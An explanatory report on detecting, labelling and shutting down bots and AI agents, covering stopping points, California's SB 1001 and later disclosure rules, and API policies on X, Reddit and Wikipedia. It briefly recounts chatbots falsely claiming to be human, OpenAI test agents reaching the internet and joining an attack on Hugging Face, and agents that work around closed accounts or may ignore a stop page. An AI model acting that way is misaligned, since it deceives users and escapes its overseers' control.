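# Identifying and shutting down automated accounts and AI agents on public platforms

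## What can be shut down, and by whom

A bot is an online account run entirely or mostly by software. Some bots post public health notices or answer a company's customers. Others inflate follower counts, push political messages or run scams. For more than a decade, companies that run social networks, forums and online shops have tried to make bots identify themselves, to find the ones that don't, and to close the ones that break the rules. More recently, AI agents have also appeared on these platforms. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal. It may hold accounts on a platform, but it is separate from them and can keep running after they are removed.

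### Bots and agents

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a bot. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, collected eighteen academic definitions and objected that many included bad intent. They define a bot as an automated account that creates, spreads or gathers content, or forms or breaks ties with other users, whatever its intent. They ran a classifier on about 200 million Twitter users who had posted about any of seven events, including elections, two superhero films and the coronavirus pandemic. It labelled about 20% of the users as bots on average, and 43% in the discussion of the 2020 US election. These figures include the classifier's errors, and they cover users discussing major events rather than everyone on Twitter.

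The older sort of bot follows a script. Its author decides in advance what to post, when to post it and which messages to answer. If the platform redesigns its login page, the script fails until someone repairs it.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent acts directly on something else, such as a flight-booking site. It also needs less instruction than traditional software because it can adapt to a loosely worded task.

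People can still disagree about which products qualify as agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, required a product to take a high-level goal without step-by-step directions and independently make at least three tool calls (requests to use an outside program, such as a browser or a database). The product also had to have write access to a computer, choose among its tools and handle more than one narrow type of task.

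How an agent is built matters more for stopping it than how it is defined. The language model takes in text and returns text. An ordinary program sends the model the goal and an account of what has happened so far, reads the reply, performs the action it names, and sends back the result, and then the cycle repeats. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people interrupt dangerous systems, points out that the model can only call for an email in its reply, and that the program sends it, using its access to the email account. Because the program is conventional software, conventional measures work on it whatever the model writes. Someone can cut its connection, close an account it uses, or revoke its credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let software act on a service).

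When a login is refused, a script stops or tries the same thing again. An agent's program passes the error message to the model, and the model's next reply may suggest a different approach.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect this flexibility to matter most to people who run many accounts at once. Older networks of fake accounts relied on repetition and rigid scripts, so the accounts resembled one another. Agents with memory could keep thousands of personas distinct, vary their wording and posting times, and adjust as real people respond. Schroeder and colleagues call such a coordinated group a swarm. Some of this is a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) describes the components as already emerging, but adds that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

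### A shop with 40 accounts

Suppose the owner of a small shop sets up an AI agent and tells it to get people talking about a new travel kettle. The agent uses 40 accounts on a social network, each posing as a satisfied customer. Its program runs on a server that the shop rents. For each step, the program calls a language model over the internet through an API (an interface for programs), using a single key that identifies the shop as the customer. The shop pays for both the server and the model with one bank card.

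The shop has 40 bots and one agent. The shop is the operator, the person or organisation that deploys the software and holds the accounts it uses. The social network is the platform, the public service on which the agent acts. The model provider is the company that runs the language model and keeps records of the calls to it, and the host is the company whose computers run the shop's program.

In other arrangements, one party fills several of these roles. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent runs on the company's own model inside a virtual computer that comes with the service, so OpenAI is both the model provider and the host. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this centralised setting, where a company runs the AI system for its users, from a decentralised one, where users run it themselves on their own or rented machines. The shop combines the two, since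 it rents the model as a service but manages its own program.

That mixture is common. Most products in the index by Staufer and colleagues rely mainly on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The exceptions are mostly products from Chinese developers that have their own models. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why operators accept this dependence. Calling a hosted model spares them the cost and engineering of running one, and gives them immediate access to the strongest models. Malicious operators make the same choice. A suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code for an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets, even though its model calls passed through an American company.

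An operator can avoid depending on a model provider by running an open-weight model, one whose files are public, on its own hardware. If the operator instead rents the same model from a service such as OpenRouter or Fireworks AI, that service can close the operator's account.

### Disclosing, detecting, disabling, halting

Dealing with bots involves at least four separate jobs, though people often speak of it as one. Success at one job may not help with the others.

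Disclosure means telling people that an account or speaker is automated. The shop could write "automated account" on all 40 profiles, and the posts would continue. Detection means working out that an account is automated when nobody has said so. The platform might identify all 40 and leave them up, because its rules permit automation or it is unsure. Disabling stops an account or credential from working on one service. Halting stops the program, or the model calls it depends on, so the agent can't act anywhere. The owner could do that by shutting down the server, even if nobody outside the shop had noticed the accounts.

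Ng and Carley add a step between finding a bot and acting against it. They call this step differentiating, and it consists of judging whether that particular bot does good or harm, which neither a label nor a detector establishes.

Disclosure is the least demanding of the four, yet Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure for 21 of their 30 agents. Seven published stable technical identifiers that a website could check, while six used browser-like identifiers and local or residential network addresses that resemble ordinary human traffic. These counts come from public documents up to the end of 2025, not from tests, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation shows. ChatGPT Agent attaches a cryptographic signature to each request, which any site can verify. Staufer therefore goes too far in concluding, in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack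 basic safety disclosures, study finds*, that website operators can no longer tell human visitors, legitimate agents and scrapers apart, though this is true of agents built to resemble human visitors.

The gap between disabling and halting showed up on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test reached the open internet and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from; OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could shut the attackers out of its systems, but it could not tell from the attack traffic which company to ask to switch them off.

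### The stopping points

Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt a running agent: the model, the program's connections to outside services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath and the power supply. The table below leaves out the last two, which are remote from a dispute over kettle advertisements, and adds the places where platforms, banks and courts can act. It applies to the shop, and its rows are not in a recommended order.

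| Stopping point | Who controls it | What they can see | What keeps running afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A post | The platform | The text, the account behind it, the time, the replies | The account, the program and everything else |
| A platform account | The platform | Sign-up details, logins, network addresses, activity on that platform | The program, the shop's other accounts, any accounts on other services |
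| An API credential for the platform | The platform that issued it | Each request that uses the credential | The program, which may be able to use the ordinary website instead |
| The model account and its key | The model provider | Text going into and out of the model, with times and the customer's account | The program, along with any instructions it has already received; it can resume with another model |
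| The server | The host | The customer, the bills, the machine's network traffic | The 40 accounts and the model account; a copy of the program can start on another server |
| The payment method | The bank or card company | Which firms charge the card, when and how much | Everything, until a bill falls due and no other card pays it |
| The operator | The shop's owner, or a court or regulator with power over the owner | Potentially all of it | Published posts, orders already placed, any copy of the program in someone else's hands |

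The platform sees what the accounts do and the model provider sees the model calls, but neither sees both. A hosting company or bank knows who its client is but may not know that the client's activity involves kettles or fake customers.

Revoking the model key is a smaller step than closing the model account, because a customer whose account stays open can usually create another key. The same is true of revoking the API credential that a platform issues to a program, and an agent that can operate a web browser may not need one.

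Perez argues that nobody can stop an agentic system entirely, because the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure company each control only part of it. That seems right for large deployments. The shop is an easier case because its owner can log in to the server and end the program in a minute, provided no copy is running elsewhere. But the owner cannot undo the program's effects, since customers have already read its posts and some have bought kettles because of them.

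Stopping an agent also depends on noticing that it needs to be stopped. Staufer and colleagues found a documented pause or stop control for 20 of their 30 agents, and none for four products that act autonomously. Some business platforms offered only a switch that stops every agent at once. These controls are for the customer, so a social network that receives an agent's posts can't use them, and a shop owner who is pleased with the sales has little reason to.

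### Closing all 40 accounts

If the platform identifies and closes all forty accounts, the program that controls them still runs on its rented server, with a working model key and a valid payment card. When the program next tries to post, the platform rejects the attempt, and the program sends that rejection to the model along with the original goal. The model may well reply by proposing new accounts.

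The program can open new accounts if its owner has given it a way to fill in the sign-up form, such as a browser, and phone numbers to receive the codes that many platforms text to new users. Vendors sell these phone verifications openly. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports average prices over the year to July 2025 of $0.08 per account for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn. At those prices, verifying a new set of 40 accounts costs between $3.20 and $4.40.

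The true cost would be somewhat higher. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked only 21% of the time, against more than 90% for another's. Many platforms now block cheap virtual numbers, and some ban a network address after a failed registration. At the 21% rate, 40 working accounts would take about 190 attempts, which would cost roughly $50 at the average US price of $0.26, even if every failure were charged. Location affects the cost more. The average verification in Japan cost $4.93, so 40 would cost nearly $200.

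When its accounts are closed, the shop loses its followers and posting history, and new accounts may draw more suspicion than old ones. If the owner never gave the agent a way to register accounts, the program will keep running on its server, getting refused and running up model charges, until the owner supplies new logins by hand. A scripted bot would be in much the same position. Fake-account vendors automated registration long before agents existed, but nobody has to rewrite an agent when the sign-up page changes.

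The agent also does not have to return to the same platform. Chan and colleagues noted that when a malfunctioning agent spams several services, one service can revoke its token and block its network address, but the agent can still reach new services. Tokens and user accounts do not identify an agent from one service to the next, so a review site where the shop's agent appeared on Tuesday could not connect it with the 40 accounts closed on Monday.

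## Requiring bots to disclose themselves: California's law and its successors

When a platform closes automated accounts, the operator can open more. Disclosure laws make it illegal for the operator to run certain bots without labeling them. California adopted the first such law in the United States, Senate Bill 1001 (SB 1001), in September 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019.

State Senator Robert Hertzberg wrote California's bot disclosure bill in response to bots that had posted about the 2016 presidential election and to the sale of fake followers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2018), an analysis of the bill for its April hearing, draws on a *New York Times* investigation of the company Devumi. Devumi had supplied more than 200 million Twitter followers to over 200,000 customers from a stock of at least 3.5 million automated accounts, which it sold many times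 over.

### What the statute prohibits

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), a person breaks the law only if all of the following are true:

- The person, who may be a human being, a company or another legal entity, uses a bot to communicate or interact online with someone in California.
- The person intends to mislead that someone about the bot's artificial identity.
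- The purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication.
- The deception serves to encourage a purchase or sale of goods or services, or to influence a vote in an election.
- The person has not disclosed that the account is a bot.

California's law defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that lobbied on the bill, welcomed this wording because it spares people who schedule tweets or set up vacation auto-replies. It may also spare most of the people behind fake accounts. On the day the Assembly passed the bill, Consumers Union (2018), the advocacy division of Consumer Reports, wrote to legislators opposing it. It argued that the typical fraudulent operation was a person helped by some software, such as one person running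 100 accounts as a full-time job.

AI agents make the definition harder to apply. The owner of the shop in the previous section wrote none of the posts about the travel kettle but typed the goal that led to them. Most readers would probably conclude that the posts are not "the result of a person", since the model chose every word. The owner's lawyer could reply, as EFF argued in 2018, that a bot's posts are often a real person's speech processed through a program.

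The two deceptions in the list are separate, and hiding the automation does not by itself violate the law. Suppose the agent posed as a human but posted only the kettle's true price and boiling time. The shop would be misleading readers about who was writing, but a prosecutor would have trouble finding anything false in the content. A prosecutor could more easily show that fake testimonials are false, because no customer wrote them.

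The prohibition in California's law covers anything "online", meaning any public-facing website or app, so on the plain wording a bot on a small forum counts. People who have written about the law often get this wrong. EFF described it as confined to platforms with at least 10 million monthly US visitors. *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure*, an article by the lawyer Richard Schwartz for the Association of Business Trial Lawyers, did the same and concluded that bots on retail websites were unaffected. But the 10 million figure appears only in the definition of "online platform", and the statute uses that term only in a clause saying that it imposes no duty on providers of such platforms. An earlier draft had defined a bot as an automated account "on an online platform", but the final text dropped those words. A court might still decide that the legislature meant large platforms only.

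Disclosure protects the operator if it is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with. Earlier drafts set rules on type size and required disclosures in video to stay on screen for at least four seconds, but the final version has no such rules. Schwartz thought that putting the word "bot" in an account's name or biography would probably be enough. The name seems safer, since people who see a post in their feed may never open the profile.

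### Four agents under the statute

The shop's 40 unlabelled accounts break the law if the owner invented the satisfied customers or approved them. Software runs the accounts, the owner wants readers to take them for people, the testimonials are false and the aim is to sell kettles. The prosecutor would also have to show that the accounts reached someone in California. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that it is often difficult or impossible to tell where somebody online is. However, a campaign on a large American social network will almost certainly reach some Californians.

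Once the owner puts "automated account" in all 40 display names, SB 1001 no longer applies, even if the accounts keep publishing invented praise. Other laws still apply, because SB 1001 adds to existing duties. California's False Advertising Law makes it a misdemeanour to sell goods with untrue or misleading statements, punishable by up to six months in jail, a fine of up to $2,500, or both.

A political agent may not need a label. Suppose an advocacy group runs one that poses as a nurse and argues on a forum for higher hospital spending, with no election or ballot measure coming up. The group would not have to label it, because the group is neither selling anything nor trying to influence how people vote in an election. It could also send a city council unlabeled messages from 500 invented residents, since councillors do not cast their votes in an election. The group would need a label if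 it ran the nurse in the month before a ballot measure on hospital funding and the nurse's stories were false.

The statute is weakest when an agent misleads people without its operator intending it. Suppose an operator tells an agent only to answer questions about a kettle. A shopper asks whether she is talking to a real person, and the agent replies that it has owned the kettle for a year. The law applies to the person who uses the bot, and its definition of a person does not include software. The operator did not intend to deceive anyone and so has not broken the law. If shoppers complain and the operator changes nothing, a prosecutor could argue that the operator now intends the deception, though tolerating a falsehood is not quite the same as intending it.

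Some chatbots have claimed to be human. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025) quotes tests that *WIRED* ran in 2024 on Meta's AI characters. One of them, a chef named Max, insisted that he was "the real deal" and that no AI was involved, although Meta had placed an AI notice beneath his name. That notice would protect Meta under SB 1001. A small operator that posted no notice would have to rely on having had no intent to deceive.

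### Enforcement

SB 1001 names no enforcer and sets no penalty. In *Siri*, a briefing on the statute, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected the Attorney General and perhaps local prosecutors to act through California's Unfair Competition Law. That law prohibits any unlawful business practice, so a business that breaks another statute can also be liable under it. It allows court orders and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but SB 1001 doesn't define what counts as one violation. The shop's maximum penalty would be $100,000 if a court counted each account as a violation, and could be many times higher if it counted each post.

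Private individuals can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have suffered an injury and lost money or property. A shopper who bought a product because of a fake review might qualify, and could seek restitution or an order to stop. A voter misled by a bot usually has not lost money or property. Even a public prosecutor might struggle with an election bot, since the law covers business practices and a volunteer's political campaign may not count as one. The electoral half of SB 1001 is therefore much harder to enforce than the commercial half.

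SB 1001 does not create a private right of action, which would let individuals sue directly under the statute, and the legislature did not explain why. Schwartz, writing for ABTL, predicted that courts would refuse to infer one. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), the California Supreme Court looked for signs that the legislature had intended a statute to allow private suits, and the legislative history of SB 1001 contains none. That history mentions enforcement only in an Assembly Appropriations Committee estimate that investigating and prosecuting violations would cost the state's Department of Justice tens of thousands of dollars. Schwartz took this to mean less than one full-time lawyer a year.

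No public enforcement action under SB 1001 has come to light in the seven years since it took effect. Prosecutors may have sent warnings or reached settlements without announcing them, and some operators may have added labels because of the law, but neither would appear in a count of public cases. California Attorney General Rob Bonta has sued Meta and TikTok over designs that he alleges addict young people, and in 2025 he issued two advisories on how existing law applies to AI. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) reported in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that his office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", which could increase its technical capacity to bring cases under SB 1001.

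Prosecutors might not use SB 1001 because conduct that meets all its elements will often be false advertising or fraud anyway, and those older laws don't require proof that software ran the account. Consumers Union made a similar point before the bill passed, citing the New York attorney general's 2009 settlement with a plastic surgery franchise accused of flooding the internet with fake positive reviews.

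### The takedown duty that the legislature deleted

The bill originally placed duties on platforms as well. The March 2018 version applied to those with at least 50 million monthly US visitors. They had to give users a way to report suspected bots, investigate each report "expeditiously", and decide whether to label or remove the account. A response within 72 hours counted as expeditious. Platforms also had to send the Attorney General bimonthly reports on the notices they received and how they responded.

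The Senate passed a version with the duty to investigate, as Techwire's *Senate OKs Bill Targeting Social Media Bots* reported. On 21 June 2018, while the bill was before the Assembly, the Legislature deleted that whole section and added the clause saying that platforms had no duty.

The case for giving platforms a duty to investigate bots rested on the platforms' incentives. The California Senate Judiciary Committee observed that a social network's success depends largely on its number of active users, which gives it a reason to overlook fake ones. Users had few if any protections of their own. Because the duty covered only the largest platforms, only companies with the staff to investigate would have to do so. After the duty was removed from the bill, Consumers Union complained that Twitter's action against bots remained entirely voluntary and that the company earned advertising revenue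 from engaging posts whether people or bots wrote them. It urged legislators to delay the bill and improve it.

EFF argued that the duty would have hurt people. Platforms can guess whether an account is automated from its network address, mouse movements or typing rhythm. But privacy tools such as Tor can make a person's network address look suspicious, and disabled people who dictate their posts can have mouse and typing patterns that look automated. Some accounts are run jointly by a person and a program. Because a platform would have had only 72 hours to act and could have complied by removing the account, it would have had little reason to have a person check each decision.

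EFF also expected people to abuse the system. Opponents had already used platforms' reporting tools to silence Black Lives Matter activists, Muslim civil rights leaders and pro-democracy campaigners in Vietnam, and a new legal deadline would have given them another way to do so. Users who contested a decision might have had to prove their identity and lose their anonymity.

EFF somewhat overstated what the bill required. A platform had to decide "whether or not" to label or remove a reported account, so it could lawfully have investigated and left the account alone. But EFF's point about incentives still holds, because the bill gave wrongly removed users no appeal. How many people the bill would have harmed depends on how accurately platforms can detect bots, which a later section covers. The legislature dropped both the deadline and the reports to the Attorney General. It could have kept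 the reports, which would have shown how many reported accounts platforms judged to be bots.

### Whether the state can compel a label

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak or to silence them. A mandatory bot label is compelled speech, and in 2018 opponents of California's bill thought its original version, which covered bots used for almost any misleading purpose, was unconstitutional. EFF (2018) told legislators that the rule would chill uses of bots ranging from poetry to political speech, including bots that poke fun at people who can't resist arguing with them. In a second letter, EFF gave the example of an artist whose work depends on the audience not knowing whether a human runs the account. A label would destroy the work, and the artist would have no other way to make the same point.

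Hertzberg acknowledged on the Senate floor that the First Amendment made the area "challenging". The June amendments limited the bill to deception meant to influence a sale or a vote, which brought it closer to ordinary fraud law and satisfied EFF.

The argument resumed in 2025, when Assembly Member Lori Wilson proposed Assembly Bill 410 (AB 410), which would have required labels on bots whatever their purpose. EFF objected again. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025) called EFF's position "debatable" and argued that language models had changed the question. A traditional program's output is its programmer's speech because the program can only deliver messages that person wrote, but a language model's developers do not write its replies and often can't predict them.

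The committee supported its position with Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social networks' right to moderate content. Barrett suggested that when an AI system makes a moderation choice, the connection between that choice and a human being's right to speak may be weaker. The committee added that courts review disclosure rules less strictly than other restrictions on speech and routinely uphold them. AB 410 also allowed a bot to discuss any subject as long as people knew it was a bot.

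These are respectable arguments, but Barrett wrote only for herself, and about algorithms that remove posts rather than ones that write them. The committee itself quoted the law professor Eugene Volokh and his co-authors, who accept that a model may be a conduit for people who carefully shape its output to express their own views. By that reasoning, the advocacy group would have a stronger claim than the kettle shop if the group had written out its case for hospital spending and told the agent to argue it.

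The committee's reasoning also exposes a weakness in SB 1001, which depends on the operator's intent. As an agent chooses its words more freely, its operator's free-speech claim weakens, but it also becomes harder to prove that the operator intended what the agent wrote. The law is therefore easiest to apply to closely scripted bots, whose operators have the best constitutional defence.

### Rules that do not depend on intent

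AB 410 omits the intent requirement, as do two bills that California enacted and Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. The table shows how these rules and SB 1001 apply to the shop's 40 unlabelled accounts.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Intent to mislead required? | Who can act, and the penalty | Would the shop need a label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1001 | In force since July 2019 | Yes | Public prosecutors, up to $2,500 per violation; people who lost money, for restitution | Yes, if the owner meant to deceive |
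| AB 410 | Never enacted | No | Public prosecutors, $1,000 per violation | Yes, unless a human oversaw the posts |
| SB 243 (companion chatbots) | In force since January 2026 | No | Injured people, at least $1,000 per violation | No |
| AB 1609 (customer-service chatbots) | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | Public prosecutors, up to $5,000, then $10,000 for each later violation | No |
| Article 50, EU AI Act | Applies since August 2026 | No | National authorities, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Probably, if the accounts address people in the EU |

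AB 410 came closest to a general rule for agents. It would have required operators of bots that communicate autonomously to ensure that the bots disclosed that they were bots on first contact, answered truthfully when asked whether they were human, and did not otherwise try to mislead people about what they were. A shop whose model claimed to have owned a kettle for a year would have been liable even if the shop had not intended to mislead anyone. Programming an opening disclosure is simple, but, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged, making sure that a model never claims to be human takes much more testing.

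The bill also had gaps. Its author agreed to exempt bots with some form of human oversight, so a shop owner who skimmed a bot's posts before they went out might have been exempt. By the time it reached the Senate, the bill defined a bot by its use of generative AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Scripted bots, including the fake followers that helped to prompt SB 1001, would apparently have fallen outside the law. The bill would also have repealed the clause declaring that platforms had no duty, but it placed every duty on whoever used the bot, so a social network would have had to label only the bots it ran itself. One supporter, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, nonetheless presented the repeal as ending an exemption.

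AB 410 passed the Assembly by 77 votes to 2 and had Microsoft's support. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) shows that the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on 29 August 2025 instead of sending it to a floor vote. It went no further before the two-year session ended on 31 August 2026, a date that WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) confirms.

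The bills that did become law cover particular products. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Platform operators must give notice that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it is. Unlike SB 1001, the law lets injured people sue for damages, which the National Law Review called "a game-changer". An amending law, set out in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps the notice requirement and adds stricter rules for children. From July 2027, operators that let children use their platforms must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is human.

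The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may not know whether general-purpose chatbots count as companions. When an agent uses an ordinary account, the law's duty may fall on no one. A swindler's agent that courts people on a dating app may meet the definition of a companion chatbot, but the duty falls on whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available. The swindler offers no platform, and the dating app offers one but never set out to provide chatbots. A court could read the words broadly enough to cover the app, though nothing suggests that the legislature intended this.

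AB 1609, whose enacted text appears in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may not represent a customer-service chatbot as human, and they must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. The definition is not limited to chatbots on the company's own website, and the disclosure must appear in the medium where the conversation takes place. A large retailer whose agent answers customers from an ordinary social media account would therefore need a label there. If the same retailer ran 40 bot accounts posing as customers, it could argue that they were advertising, not customer service. If that argument succeeded, a prosecutor would have to rely on SB 1001 and older laws on deception.

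The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Article 50 first requires suppliers to design any AI system intended to interact directly with people so that they learn they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction begins, unless this is already obvious. A shop that built its own agent around a rented model may count as the supplier. If the shop bought a finished agent, the duty would fall on the vendor, who might argue that the product was intended for browsing and filling in forms rather than talking to people.

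The article also requires organisations that use AI in their work to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The advocacy group's invented nurse, who needs a label in California only when a vote approaches, might need one in Europe at any time. The group could still contest whether an argument on a forum is published to inform the public.

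## Setting the terms of automated access: API rules, registration and labels

A platform can require bots to be labelled even where no law does. It sets its own terms of use, so it can block an undeclared bot without having to show that anyone meant to deceive, which a Californian prosecutor must show under SB 1001. How well it can enforce those terms depends on how the bot connects. Software that uses the platform's API has to present a credential with every request, and the platform can cancel that credential. It is harder to identify software that logs in to the ordinary website as a customer, because its activity looks much like the customer's.

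### How an API key gives a platform control

Suppose the kettle shop's agent posts through the social network's API. Details differ between platforms, but the usual sequence is this:

1. The owner registers as a developer, gives contact details, describes the program and accepts the platform's rules. Some platforms review the application before going further.
2. The platform issues a key for the program, with a list of permissions. A program that may publish posts may have no permission to read private messages.
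3. The owner authorises the program on each of the 40 accounts. Most platforms use OAuth for this, a standard that lets account holders admit a program without giving it their passwords. The platform issues a separate token for each account.
4. The program sends the key and a token with each request. The platform's server checks that both are valid, that the permissions cover the action and that the program is within its rate limit, the number of requests it may make in a given period. The server then carries out the request and logs it.
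5. To cut the program off, the platform marks the key as invalid, and its servers refuse the next request.

The rate limit caps the damage before anyone notices a problem. If each account could post 50 times a day, the 40 accounts could publish 2,000 posts about kettles a day, so the platform needs a limit on the program as well as on each account. The log also lists all 40 accounts under one developer, while readers see what seem to be unrelated happy customers. If the agent used the website instead of the API, the platform would have to infer the connection from network addresses and behaviour.

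Revoking the program's key cuts off API access for all 40 accounts at once, including any that the platform had not yet linked to the campaign, while revoking a single account's token cuts off only that account. Either way, the existing posts stay up, the accounts keep their followers and the program keeps running, as it does when the platform closes accounts.

After the platform cuts off its API access, an agent can still log in through the website if the owner gave it a browser and the 40 passwords. If the owner used OAuth as intended, the agent has only API tokens, which can't be used to log in to the website.

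### The rules on X, Reddit and Wikipedia

X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, allow automation only through the API. Scripting the website can lead to permanent suspension. The rules also prohibit posting similar content from several accounts and running several accounts for substantially the same purpose, so the shop's campaign would break the rules even if all 40 profiles carried a label. An operator may run related accounts that do different things, such as X's example of separate accounts that announce when the Hubble Space Telescope passes over different cities.

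X's automation rules are strictest for replies. A bot may reply only to people who have invited contact, may send only one reply per interaction and must let people opt out. It may not search for a keyword, such as "kettle", and reply to everyone who used it. A reply bot that uses AI also needs X's explicit written approval in advance. An agent that only publishes its own posts doesn't need that approval, but X's other rules still apply to it.

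X's labelling requirement is less clear. *About automated account labels* describes a label under the profile name that links the bot to its manager's human-run account, and states that the automation rules make this compulsory. The current automation rules contain no such requirement, but the checklist in X's *Developer Agreement* includes it in a short parenthesis. The label page also still describes a test group that accounts join by invitation. Taken together, the documents indicate that a label is necessary, but a developer who reads only the "Automation rules" page could miss this.

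Linking each automated account to a human-run account is still a good idea. A label alone would show only that the kettle posts come from software. The link would also show who runs the software, and 40 links to the same shopkeeper would reveal the campaign.

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced labels for automated accounts on 25 March 2026 in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes two labels. "Developer Platform App" marks programs built with Reddit's own tools, and "App" marks other automated accounts that developers have registered or Reddit has identified. Both have appeared on account profiles since 31 March. Reddit encouraged developers to keep automation and personal use in separate accounts, and offered some of them a bounty for moving existing apps onto its developer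 platform.

The two labels reflect a difference in how much control Reddit has over an app. Reddit runs Developer Platform apps on its own servers, so removing one stops the program. With an outside app, Reddit can only disable the account and the credentials, as in the kettle case.

The label depends on who operates the account, not on who wrote the text. PPC Land (2026) reports that Huffman declined to set a sitewide rule on AI-generated writing. A shop owner who pasted AI-written praise into Reddit by hand would therefore get no label. A volunteer moderator might get one for running a small script, even if she typed every comment herself. Agents that browse Reddit without registering fall outside the scheme until their behaviour looks suspicious. Reddit may then ask for proof that a person is present.

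Wikipedia approves bots in public. On the English-language edition, an operator files a request explaining what the bot will do, how often and with what code. Other editors comment, and a member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, usually allows a short trial and inspects the edits before deciding. The bot needs its own account, and its page must identify the operator. Approval covers only the task described, so an operator who wants a spelling bot to start adding references has to apply again.

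Wikipedia's bot policy is also meant to limit the damage from faulty bots. It suggests about one edit every ten seconds for work that isn't urgent. At that rate, a faulty bot that nobody noticed for an hour would damage about 360 articles. Many bots' pages have a large emergency shut-off button that takes an administrator straight to the form for blocking the account. Some operators also program their bots to check a particular page before each edit and stop if any editor has changed it to "off".

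That last arrangement comes closer to halting a program than anything X or Reddit can do to one on somebody else's server. It relies on the operator's cooperation, but it could suit language-model agents if the operator puts the check in the conventional program that carries out the edits, where it would apply regardless of the model's output. If the operator only mentioned the stop page in the model's instructions, the model might overlook it or find a reason to keep editing.

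| | X | Reddit | English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the bot | X, with specific written approval for AI reply bots | Reddit, through registration and its review of API access | The Bot Approvals Group, after public discussion |
| Who answers for it | The account holder; the developer can also lose API access | The registered developer | The operator named on the bot's page |
| Who can stop it | X | Reddit; volunteer moderators within their own community | Any administrator; any editor, if the bot has a stop page |
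| How fast | At once when X acts, but with no published deadline for acting | The same | At once, and several hundred administrators can act alone |

Revoking access takes moments on any platform. The delay comes earlier, while somebody notices the problem and persuades a person with the right permissions to act. Wikipedia has given those permissions to many people, which works because a mistaken block is visible to everyone and easy to reverse. A commercial platform would take a larger risk by letting hundreds of volunteers revoke access, since a mistake could shut down a customer's business.

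### When the agent uses its owner's login

All of these arrangements depend on the software having its own credential, which a browser agent may not have. As Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains, the agent runs inside an ordinary web browser and can share the browser's cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in. When it does, it can open a shop's or bank's site already signed in as the user.

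If software uses a person's login, the site can't block the software without also locking out the person, who may need the account to pay rent. If the software connects through an API token instead, the site can revoke the token and leave the person's account alone.

*US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* (Tom's Hardware, 23 October 2026), based on reporting by Axios, names Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the institutions that were blocking AI agents and changing their terms of service. They had detected agents inside customer accounts, some of them attempting transactions. Customers had often given the agents permission, but bank policies commonly require customers to keep control of their accounts and not share them with anyone. Executives feared that an agent might move money without the customer's explicit instruction, and the banks had trouble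 telling agents from people.

A ban in the terms of service does not solve that last problem, but it gives a bank grounds to restrict an account when it finds an agent, and perhaps an argument about who bears the loss if the agent sends money to the wrong place. A customer whose agent behaves well has little reason to tell the bank about it. Tokens with limited permissions would serve banks and customers better. Many US banks already issue them to budgeting apps, which mostly need to read balances, though permission to pay bills is harder to grant.

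### Amazon and Perplexity

The most detailed public dispute over such agents concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Its assistant can search Amazon, compare products and buy them through the user's account.

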